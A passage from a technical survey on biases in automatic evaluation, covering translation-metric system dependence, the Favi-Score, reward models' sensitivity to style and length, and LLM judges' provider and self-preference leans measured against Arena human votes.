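| ONLINE-M | −5.433 | 12 | 0.820 | 15 | 0.526 |
| ANVITA | −6.078 | 13 | 0.830 | 13 | 1.475 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | −6.360 | 14 | 0.825 | 14 | 1.634 |
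| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 | 15 | 0.831 | 12 | 1.996 |

The *system dependence* of a metric, or *SysDep*, is its highest Expected Deviation minus its lowest. For XCOMET that is 1.996 − (−0.820) = 2.816 points on the human scale.

Random error could produce most of this range, because it makes a pooled curve shrink the differences between systems. The pooled curve's estimates for the 15 systems, plotted against their mean human ratings, fall near a straight line with a slope of 0.47, so a one-point difference between systems shrinks to about half a point. The best and worst systems are 4.47 points apart by human rating, so uniform shrinkage of this size would give a SysDep of about 0.53 × 4.47 = 2.4 even if the systems did not differ in offset.

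Lan-BridgeMT was the best of 15 systems for Chinese to English, where XCOMET's pooled curve underrates it by 0.82. It was eighth of 12 for English to German, where its Expected Deviation is zero, and last of 12 for Hebrew to English, where the curve overrates it by 0.97. If XCOMET consistently scored this system's way of translating too high or too low, the sign of the deviation would probably not follow the system's rank so closely.

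SysDep therefore measures how uninformative a metric is as well as how unevenly it scores systems. If a metric's scores carried no information, its pooled curve would be flat, every system would get the same estimate, and its SysDep would be 4.47 points, the gap between the best and worst systems. BLEU, an old metric based on word overlap, has a SysDep of 4.23 for this language pair. Random-sysname, the baseline that scores systems by name, has a SysDep of 4.53.

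Shrinkage can't explain the order of NLLB-Greedy and ONLINE-M, however. Human raters put NLLB-Greedy 1.14 points below ONLINE-M, but XCOMET gives it the higher mean score, 0.831 against 0.820. In the two-cause model, the order of the mean scores reverses only if NLLB-Greedy's offset exceeds ONLINE-M's by more than 1.14 points on the human scale. Both offsets seem to contribute, since the pooled estimate is 0.37 too high for NLLB-Greedy and 0.50 too low for ONLINE-M compared with the straight line.

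A curved relationship between score and quality could also explain the reversal, since it can change the order of two systems' means if one system's output is more uneven than the other's. But the isotonic curve allows for a bend, and NLLB-Greedy still comes out above ONLINE-M, at −4.58 against −4.91. Chance is another possible explanation, since the human ratings cover a limited number of segments.

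To test whether chance could explain SysDep, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split one system's ratings in half ten times and treated the 20 halves as separate systems. For XCOMET on Chinese to English, the largest SysDep from any system's halves was 0.68, while the Expected Deviations of NLLB-Greedy and ONLINE-M differ by 1.47, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this pair. Chance is harder to rule out for English to German, which has only 460 rated segments per system. There, the split halves gave a SysDep of up to 2.44, close to the 2.83 between real systems. The test also can't show how much of SysDep comes from shrinkage between good and bad systems, because two halves of one system's output have the same average quality.

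The reversal also depends on the metric. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, scores ONLINE-M above NLLB-Greedy, as the human raters do. Its SysDep of 1.58 is the lowest of any metric for this language pair.

### Favoritism in pairwise ratings

Many evaluations record only which of two outputs is better. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, measure favoritism in such data by asking which system benefits from a metric's errors. Humans and the metric each prefer system A, prefer system B or call a tie, and any disagreement counts as an error by the metric. An error that reverses a preference has a weight of 2, and an error that creates or removes a tie has a weight of 1. The weight is positive if the error helps A and negative if it helps B. The Favi-Score is the average weight per error, from −2 to 2. It is also equal to

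(A's margin under the metric − A's margin under humans) / number of errors,

where the margin is wins minus losses. In one of their examples, humans prefer A in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and B in 300, a margin of 300. The metric prefers A in 470 and B in 220, a margin of 250. The metric makes 480 errors, so the Favi-Score is −50 / 480, or −0.10. Although it is wrong almost half the time, its errors nearly cancel and it picks the right winner. A Favi-Score of zero guarantees the right winner, however many errors there are.

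A nonzero Favi-Score doesn't prove that a metric favors one system's style. Suppose humans prefer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and a metric reverses one verdict in five at random. It reverses 16 of A's wins and 4 of B's, so A still wins by 68 to 32, but its margin falls from 60 to 36. The Favi-Score is −24 / 20 = −1.2, which looks like strong favoritism toward B even though the metric treats the two systems identically. Random errors help the weaker system because it has more losses to reverse.

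Ties can have the opposite effect. In English-to-German data from 2022, human raters preferred Online-W to another system, JDExploreAcademy, in 24.1% of cases and the reverse in 18.6%, with ties in the rest. The metric COMET-22, which almost never gives a tie, scored Online-W higher in 57.5% of cases and JDExploreAcademy higher in 42.2%. Online-W's lead was therefore 15.3 points under COMET-22, compared with 5.5 under human ratings. If a metric breaks human ties mostly in favor of the better system, it will seem to favor strong systems and disfavor weak ones. This might explain why COMET-22 seems to disfavor M2M100, which ranks last under both the metric and human ratings.

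Changes in rank are better evidence. Human raters placed a human reference translation and Online-W at the top, but COMET-22 ranked the reference much lower and QUARTZ_TuneReranking much higher than the raters did. The name QUARTZ_TuneReranking suggests that the system generates several candidate translations and chooses among them. Choosing by a metric inflates the system's scores on that metric and on others that share its errors. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favor systems that re-rank their output, and says that a human ranking will replace it. Re-ranking doesn't account for every offset. NLLB-Greedy, as its name indicates, takes the most likely next word at each step, so it has no candidates to choose from.

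*Favi-Score* tests metrics on chatbots, summarization and two years of translation data. Every metric shows some favoritism, most of all in summarization. Across pairs of systems, the size of the Favi-Score had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the metric's accuracy on individual comparisons, so the usual accuracy benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a metric will favor one of two particular systems. The chatbot results are the least certain because they rest on only 50 human ratings per pair of systems.

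### Newer reward models

The 24 policies that Zhu and colleagues compared with Arena ratings date from 2024 or earlier, and the translation systems date from 2022 and 2023. Offsets depend on both the policy and the reward model, and both have changed since then, so the specific numbers may not hold for current policies and reward models.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether more recent reward models have a related problem, in which the reward depends on how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. Four of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth was an older model for comparison. They collected 4,800 responses written by a range of language models and measured how probable each response was under each of ten open models, relative to the other nine.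 A response that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. They then correlated this resemblance with the reward.

The correlations between resemblance to a language model's writing and reward rank were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for the five reward models. For particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, so resemblance to one model's writing could account for 4 to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. The newest reward models were about as sensitive to this resemblance as the old one, which suggests that better benchmark results have not removed the association.

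Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations to mean that style contaminates the rewards, and the correlations held when they changed the set of language models and the way they measured probability. But they had no human ratings of the responses. If text that resembles a certain model's writing really is better, an unbiased reward model would also give it higher scores.

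## LLM judges set against human votes

In earlier comparisons with Arena ratings, reward models scored responses that the voters had never seen, so the source of a mismatch was uncertain. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a 2026 study by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, avoids this problem by having LLM judges assess battles from the Arena. Each battle is a question and two responses that one user had voted on. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, judging prompt and analysis code before they collected the verdicts.

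### Five judges and 4,000 battles

The battles come from a public Arena release with votes from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept battles with a single question and a clear winner, and selected nine policies that had met often enough to give 33 pairs. Their main analysis uses 4,000 battles. The five judges are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers had planned a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, giving a logistical reason.

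Each judge compared the two responses in every battle twice, once in each order, and chose a winner or a tie each time. A policy won the battle only if the judge chose it both times; otherwise, the battle counted as a tie.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the voters. Cohen's kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The sample contains no tied votes, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement and lowers kappa. The third column therefore estimates how often the judge agreed with the voter when it picked a winner. The estimate uses kappa and the tie rate, and assumes that voters chose the left and right responses equally often.

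| Judge | Kappa | Agreement when the judge named a winner | Kendall correlation with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order from the human ranking (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted low agreement on single battles but a median rank correlation above 0.8, because errors on individual responses often cancel when a judge ranks policies. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, as they expected, but the median rank correlation was only 0.67.

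In the larger study by Gera and colleagues, the best LLM judge reached 0.83, and several others came close. Their 63 policies probably included many pairs with large differences in quality, which are easy to rank correctly. They also reported each judge model's result with its best prompt and averaging method, while Han and Kim used one prompt throughout. In Gera and colleagues' results, the prompt format mattered almost as much as the judge model. Asking for a direct rating generally worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference response.

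Rank correlations over nine policies are also too coarse to show whether a judge's errors are systematic. Every judge's correlation, including Luna's, falls within the range Han and Kim would expect if the judge's disagreements with voters were random.

### Which policies each judge favors

To look for systematic errors, Han and Kim measured how much each judge leaned toward each provider's policies. For each provider, they took the battles in which exactly one response came from that provider, scored a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and subtracted the average human score from the judge's average. A lean of +0.10 means the judge gave the provider's policies 10 points more per 100 battles than voters did. The providers appear in order of their best policy in the human ranking.

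| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic | Own provider minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.190 | −0.159 | +0.101 | +0.173 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.169 | −0.154 | +0.072 | +0.129 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.032 | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.145 | −0.125 | +0.245 | −0.039 |
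| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.062 | −0.105 | −0.110 | +0.193 |

The leans differ between judges, and the judge's provider does not reliably predict them. Opus and Sonnet favor Anthropic's policies, but Haiku disfavors them. OpenAI's Luna leans most strongly toward Anthropic and scores OpenAI's own policies slightly below the human average. These leans affect rankings. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine policies, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

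Random error could produce some of this pattern, because it raises the scores of weaker policies, and voters ranked the three Anthropic policies seventh, eighth and ninth. But it can't explain why Haiku and Flash-Lite score those three even lower than voters do. It also can't easily explain why Opus and Sonnet mark down the Alibaba and Mistral policies, which voters ranked in the middle, at fifth and sixth.

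Haiku and Flash-Lite may be exaggerating differences that voters also see. Gera and colleagues call this property *decisiveness*. When people preferred one policy to another about 80% of the time, their Llama-405B judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. They suggest that human win rates may be less extreme because voters' tastes differ, or that judges may rely on shortcuts to recognize strong policies. Haiku and Flash-Lite both rate Google and OpenAI, whose policies hold the top four places in the human ranking, more favorably than voters do, and rate everyone else less favorably. Haiku leans toward Google nearly as much as Flash-Lite does, so Flash-Lite's lean isn't good evidence of self-preference.

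Gera and colleagues corrected for decisiveness before measuring bias. They fitted a curve relating each judge's win rates to the human ones, then averaged a policy's departures from that curve over all its opponents. Large biases remained. For example, humans ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but the judges gave it a median rank of 38. Judges tended to produce worse rankings when their biases varied more from policy to policy (a correlation of −0.56) and better rankings when they were more decisive (0.55). Some judges favored the policy built on the same model as themselves, but not consistently across ways of prompting them.

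### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge can also favor other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias is easy to mistake for a difference in quality. Its judges came from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and compared responses from the same four families on 194 prompts. No judge assessed its own responses. Judging each pair in both orders gave 9,312 verdicts.

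The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's responses 0.076 higher than the other three judges did. Qwen's responses averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others. Yi's responses, which were the weakest, averaged 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families hides this similarity, because the families differ in response quality. By that comparison, the Qwen judge appears to strongly favor its own family, with a gap of 0.160 (0.620 against 0.460), while the Yi judge appears to show no favoritism (0.497 against 0.501).

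The algebra shows what goes wrong. Write judge j's average score for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the family's general strength in the eyes of the panel and γ_jc is the extra that judge j gives it. Both b and γ average to zero across the families, and γ also averages to zero across the judges. Comparing one judge's score for its own family f with its scores for the other three gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with favoritism. Comparing different judges' scores for family f gives (4/3)γ_ff, and the strength cancels. Measured this way, the extra was 0.034 for Llama and 0.084 for Gemma, and the average over the four families was 0.067.

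Awuni and colleagues checked these results against human judgments on 248 comparisons. Adding the human verdict to their regression changed the coefficient for a shared family from 0.370 to 0.382, so human-judged quality did not explain the preference. The check is rough because the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labeled.

Familiarity may be part of the explanation. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. Adding this probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues don't interpret the 61% as the share of the effect caused by familiarity, because text that is easy to predict may also be better. Separating predictability from quality requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

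The same comparison between judges also applies to the provider leans above. The human votes cancel, so noise in them doesn't affect the result.

- For Google's policies, Flash-Lite's lean is +0.155 and the average of the other four judges is +0.046.
- For OpenAI's policies, Luna's lean is −0.074 and the average of the others is +0.052.
- For Anthropic's policies, the three Anthropic judges average +0.023, while Luna and Flash-Lite average +0.068.

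Only Google's judge rates its own provider higher than the other judges do. The open-weight results may differ because those judges and policies came from the same model releases. Han and Kim's judges are mostly much newer than the policies being compared, so they may resemble those policies less. Comparing judges with each other also can't reveal a bias they all share, because that bias cancels out along with the quality.

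Judges' preference for their own responses seems more consistent. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, some of which included the judge's own response. According to Han and Kim's summary, most judges favored both their own responses and those of sibling models.

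The human votes provide a baseline for quality that many studies of self-preference lack. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model may favor its own responses because they are better. Errors on difficult questions can also look like self-preference, because a judge that gets a question wrong may accept a wrong answer from any model, itself included. After allowing for such errors, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of earlier self-preference results remained statistically significant. The size of the effect also varies with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

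### Why more verdicts do not remove a lean

Collecting more verdicts from a judge reduces sampling error but leaves the judge's bias unchanged. If that bias reverses the voters' ranking, more verdicts make the wrong result more likely. Suppose voters prefer policy X to policy Y in 60% of battles, while the judge would prefer X in only 45% in the long run. The judge has a 31% chance of picking X as the overall winner with 25 verdicts, about 16% with 101, and below 0.1% with 1,001.

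Han and Kim tested this on the 23 policy pairs whose human win rate was at least 10 percentage points from 50%. For each pair, they repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples favored the same policy as the full set of votes.

| Source of verdicts | Pairs settled with 25 | Pairs that needed 50 or 100 | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
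| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

For most pairs, 25 human votes were enough to settle the winner, but eight pairs took 50 or more. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled all but one pair with 25 verdicts, so where these two judges agree with the voters, their verdicts are less noisy than individual human votes. Sonnet, Opus and Luna never settled on the human winner for 26%, 35% and 70% of the pairs, respectively.

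In some of these cases the judge's win rate may be too close to 50%, and a much larger sample could settle the matter. In others the judge clearly favors the wrong policy. Among the pairs with a statistically significant human winner, Luna's result was significant on 14 and contradicted the voters on seven of those. A judge that only added noise would rarely do this, because noise moves win rates toward 50% but not far past it. Opus and Sonnet each contradicted the voters on two pairs.

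Error bars on a leaderboard usually don't show such cases. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) notes that common practice treats the judge as perfectly accurate and counts only sampling uncertainty. The intervals then narrow as verdicts accumulate, even around the wrong win rate. A set of human votes can reveal the error, but even a corrected judge can reduce the number of human labels needed only by a limited amount.

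### What agreement between judges shows

When people lack human labels, they often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs where human votes significantly favored one side.

| Judge or judges | Pairs with a significant conclusion | Conclusions that match the voters |
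|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. When Luna was one of the two judges, they agreed on a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. If two judges disagree, at least one is unreliable on that pair. Agreement is less informative, since both judges may have made the same mistake.

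Judges seem to share many errors. In the battles where all three cheaper judges named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could noisy votes.

Suppose that the voter picks the worse response in a quarter of battles, and that each judge does so in 15%, independently of the voter and the other judges. Each judge then disagrees with the voter in 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 32.5% of battles. Cubing that gives an expected rate of 3.4% for all three. The actual rate is

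0.25 × 0.85³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ = 15.6%,

because every competent judge disagrees with a voter who picks the worse response. These numbers are close to the observed ones, although the judges in the example share no bias at all.

Han and Kim found some support for this explanation. When they averaged over a pair's battles, which cancels much of the noise in single votes, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. Shared disagreements were also rarer for pairs where voters had a stronger preference.

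Arena's twelve judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time. In the example above, twelve unanimous judges would match the vote about 75% of the time. From Arena's figure alone, we can't tell whether its votes are noisier, perhaps because newer models are closer in quality, or its judges share a taste that voters lack.

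Combining judges into a panel has the same limits. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite achieved alone. They cite a similar result from Kohli (2026), where judges on a panel assessing logical relations between sentences made strongly correlated errors, and the panel did no better than the best single judge.

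Results also depend on which judges are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across the four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Judges favoring their own family don't explain all of this, because some judges were unstable in other ways. Gemma, as the only judge, differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, but it also changed its verdict in 78.8% of cases when the order of the responses was reversed.

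Random inconsistency can't explain such a high rate. If a judge independently picks the response it generally prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's choices must therefore have depended on position, and it probably chose the first response about 88% of the time. Counting reversed verdicts as ties removes the advantage of coming first but also hides any family preference in those comparisons.

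### Voters as the standard

These results measure how well judges agree with human voters, but the voters may be wrong. Averaging many votes removes the noise from individual taste, but not preferences that voters share, such as the preference for certain formatting that Elo ratings already reflect.

The larger Anthropic judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but their data doesn't test this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which has labels for expert preferences, and on JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on preferences and 20th on correctness, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on preferences and fifth on correctness.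 A judge can therefore match people's preferences well and still be poor at identifying the correct answer.

The larger Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on correctness, compared with 0.65 for Haiku 4.5, which fits Han and Kim's suggestion. But Opus 4.6 also matched the experts' preferences slightly better than Haiku (0.49 against 0.44). If the same holds for Opus 5.5, its disagreement with Arena voters may reflect a difference between casual users and experts. Arena now publishes a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

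Correctness is a weaker defense for tasks that have no correct answer. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing professionals compared advertising ideas from 16 models, and the rankings from three LLM-judge setups correlated weakly and inconsistently with theirs. The professionals' ranking is also imprecise. Their favorite model would beat their least favorite only about 61% of the time, so small errors could rearrange much of the ranking.

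Reasoning settings may also have affected the judges, since Luna ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet used a low level. Han and Kim can't tell whether Luna's poor agreement comes from the model or from this setting, and their result on agreement between judges depends on Luna. Either way, an evaluator who ran Luna with reasoning off would get the same distorted ranking.

On nearly the same battles, Luna's average score for Anthropic's policies is 0.355 higher than Flash-Lite's, so at least one of the two judges must be wrong by about half that gap, 0.18, or more. This would still be true if a better measure of quality replaced the human votes, though the change could affect which judge has the larger error.

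## Experiments that isolate style, length and authorship

When two judges disagree about a policy, human votes can show which judge agrees less with the voters, but not what in the responses caused the difference. One policy's responses may at once be longer, more heavily formatted, warmer in tone and more often correct than another's. GPT-6 Luna's lean toward Anthropic's policies could come from any of these differences. Experiments narrow the possible causes by holding most of these factors fixed. To study style, researchers change a response's form while keeping its content, and to study authorship, they compare responses of about equal quality from different authors.

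### Same content, different form

Early benchmarks for reward models often paired a good response from a strong language model with a bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by favoring the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect response to most prompts. The errors are subtle. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When an extra clause made the wrong answer longer, its score rose to 4.66.

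GPT-4o also rewrote the responses in plainer styles, so each one has a short summary version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Easy* accuracy is measured on pairs where the correct response has the more elaborate style, *normal* accuracy on pairs where the styles match, and *hard* accuracy on pairs where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy on all three.

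The table shows four scorers from the 2024 results and a newer reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained the newer model in two ways in *Patterning in Practice*.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| BTRM | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
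| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork reward model had the best overall accuracy in 2024, but it did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs. A more elaborate style affected its scores about as much as correctness did. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred the wrong answer in those subjects.

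SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy when the correct response is the plainer one. BTRM has the largest accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. It appears to be the same reward model that had the lowest Mismatch Degree for Gemma-SimPO, so that low figure is poor evidence that style doesn't affect BTRM's scores.

The short responses in RM-Bench contain less information than the detailed ones. In the chat prompts, the correct summaries average 40 tokens (pieces of words) and the detailed versions average 351. A reader who wanted an explanation might reasonably find the summary less helpful, so preferring the longer response is an error only if the criterion is correctness. Removing Markdown from a detailed response isolates style better than shortening it does, but hard accuracy averages over both changes.

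Wang and colleagues trace the preference for style to the training data. They cite evidence that the chosen response in open preference datasets is the longer one 56 to 63% of the time, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. To test whether reweighting the data could remove the preference, they estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on easy and hard pairs. They then retrained the same model on the same data, using weights expected to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones.

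Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while normal accuracy fell by only 1.5. The model therefore became less reliant on style without getting better at spotting errors. The drop on easy pairs is expected, because some of those correct answers had come from style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that earlier correction methods also gained hard accuracy and lost easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose their weights using RM-Bench itself, which probably inflates the result. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

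The Gemma model isn't representative of the best current reward models. Wang and colleagues credit the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, with the strongest resistance to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Fein and colleagues still found that the series' rewards varied with how closely a response resembled particular language models' writing, so resistance to the styles in RM-Bench doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

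### Judges that reward length and judges that don't

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports similar tests on five LLM judges. In the style test, the judge compares the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, with the order balanced. In the length test, it compares a response with a version about 2.8 times as long that adds elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the Markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it picks the other version, so it runs from −1 to 1.

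| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five judges favored Markdown, though GPT-4o only slightly. Their length preferences differed. The two Gemini judges and Llama favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned toward the shorter one. With only 50 length pairs, chance could account for Claude's −0.12, but not for the gap between Claude and Llama. The study covers only one or two judges per company, all older than those that Han and Kim tested, so these preferences may not hold for newer models from the same companies.

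A preference for length is easy to miss when longer responses are better. Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. Llama and Claude scored similarly on that test, although they differ by 0.56 on padded responses.

Some preference for Markdown is legitimate if people like it too. On 30 of the style pairs, two annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is too small to estimate the human rate precisely, but the judges at the upper end clearly exceed it.

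Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, though most of the preference remained. This gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning reduces bias, since the judge stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

### Same quality, different author

Self-preference is harder to test because a researcher can't change a response's author while keeping everything else the same. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead matches responses by quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every response from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two responses to the same prompt counted as equal in quality if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25.

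Each model then judged its own responses against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues recorded how often it chose its own response both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of equal responses by two other models, designated one response in each pair, and recorded how often the judge chose that one both times. Their measure is

self-preference = own response chosen twice − designated response chosen twice.

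LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at +0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it chose other models' responses over its own. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own responses, nine significantly disfavored them, and three had values near zero.

Some of the 20 models judged too erratically for their self-preference values to mean much. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, identified the better response in only 55% of pairs with a large quality difference. Self-preference varied among the thirteen models that got at least 80% of such pairs right: six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

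Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If a judge compares two responses by other models, J and K, and chooses J both times, the pair counts toward the baseline when J is the designated response but not when K is. Each is designated equally often, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever it prefers. A judge that always chose the response with more Markdown, and always wrote the most Markdown itself, would score 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 without any ability to recognize its own work. If it always wrote the least, it would score −0.5. The values therefore combine self-preference itself with how well a model's writing suits its own preferences as a judge.

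The matching on quality also depends on how accurately two models rated the responses. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.54 points per response, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal. Yang and colleagues checked the matching against three human experts on pairs deliberately chosen to be close, and the matching agreed with the experts on 79.8% of them.

Random errors in the ratings also make a strong model that judges accurately seem to favor itself. As in the two-cause model, when a strong and a weak policy receive the same noisy score, the strong policy's response is better on average. The two raters can also have policy offsets. If they overrate Claude's style, they match its responses with better ones, and Claude may be right to choose those over its own.

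### Checking self-preference against correct answers

Tasks with checkable answers don't require judges to define quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether responses met requirements that a program could verify, such as avoiding commas or passing a software test. They measured how often a judge passed responses that had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

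On software tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models and 0.83 for the largest Qwen model. On the formatting instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two of the twelve were statistically significant. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts on software tests right, so its ratio of 20 compares small error rates. Difficulty may also explain part of that ratio, since a strong model tends to fail on problems where mistakes are hard to see. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and judge quality.

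Roytburg and colleagues control for difficulty more directly. When a judge's own response is worse than its rival, they replace it with another model's response that is also worse than the rival, and ask the judge again. Any difference between the two votes is specific to the judge's own text. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior responses an average vote probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior responses. Gemma-2-9b gave its own inferior responses 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. On a reading comprehension test, Llama's difference was −7.6 points, so no self-preference remained. The correction therefore removes all of the apparent self-preference in some cases and only about half in others.

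### Preference for a judge's students

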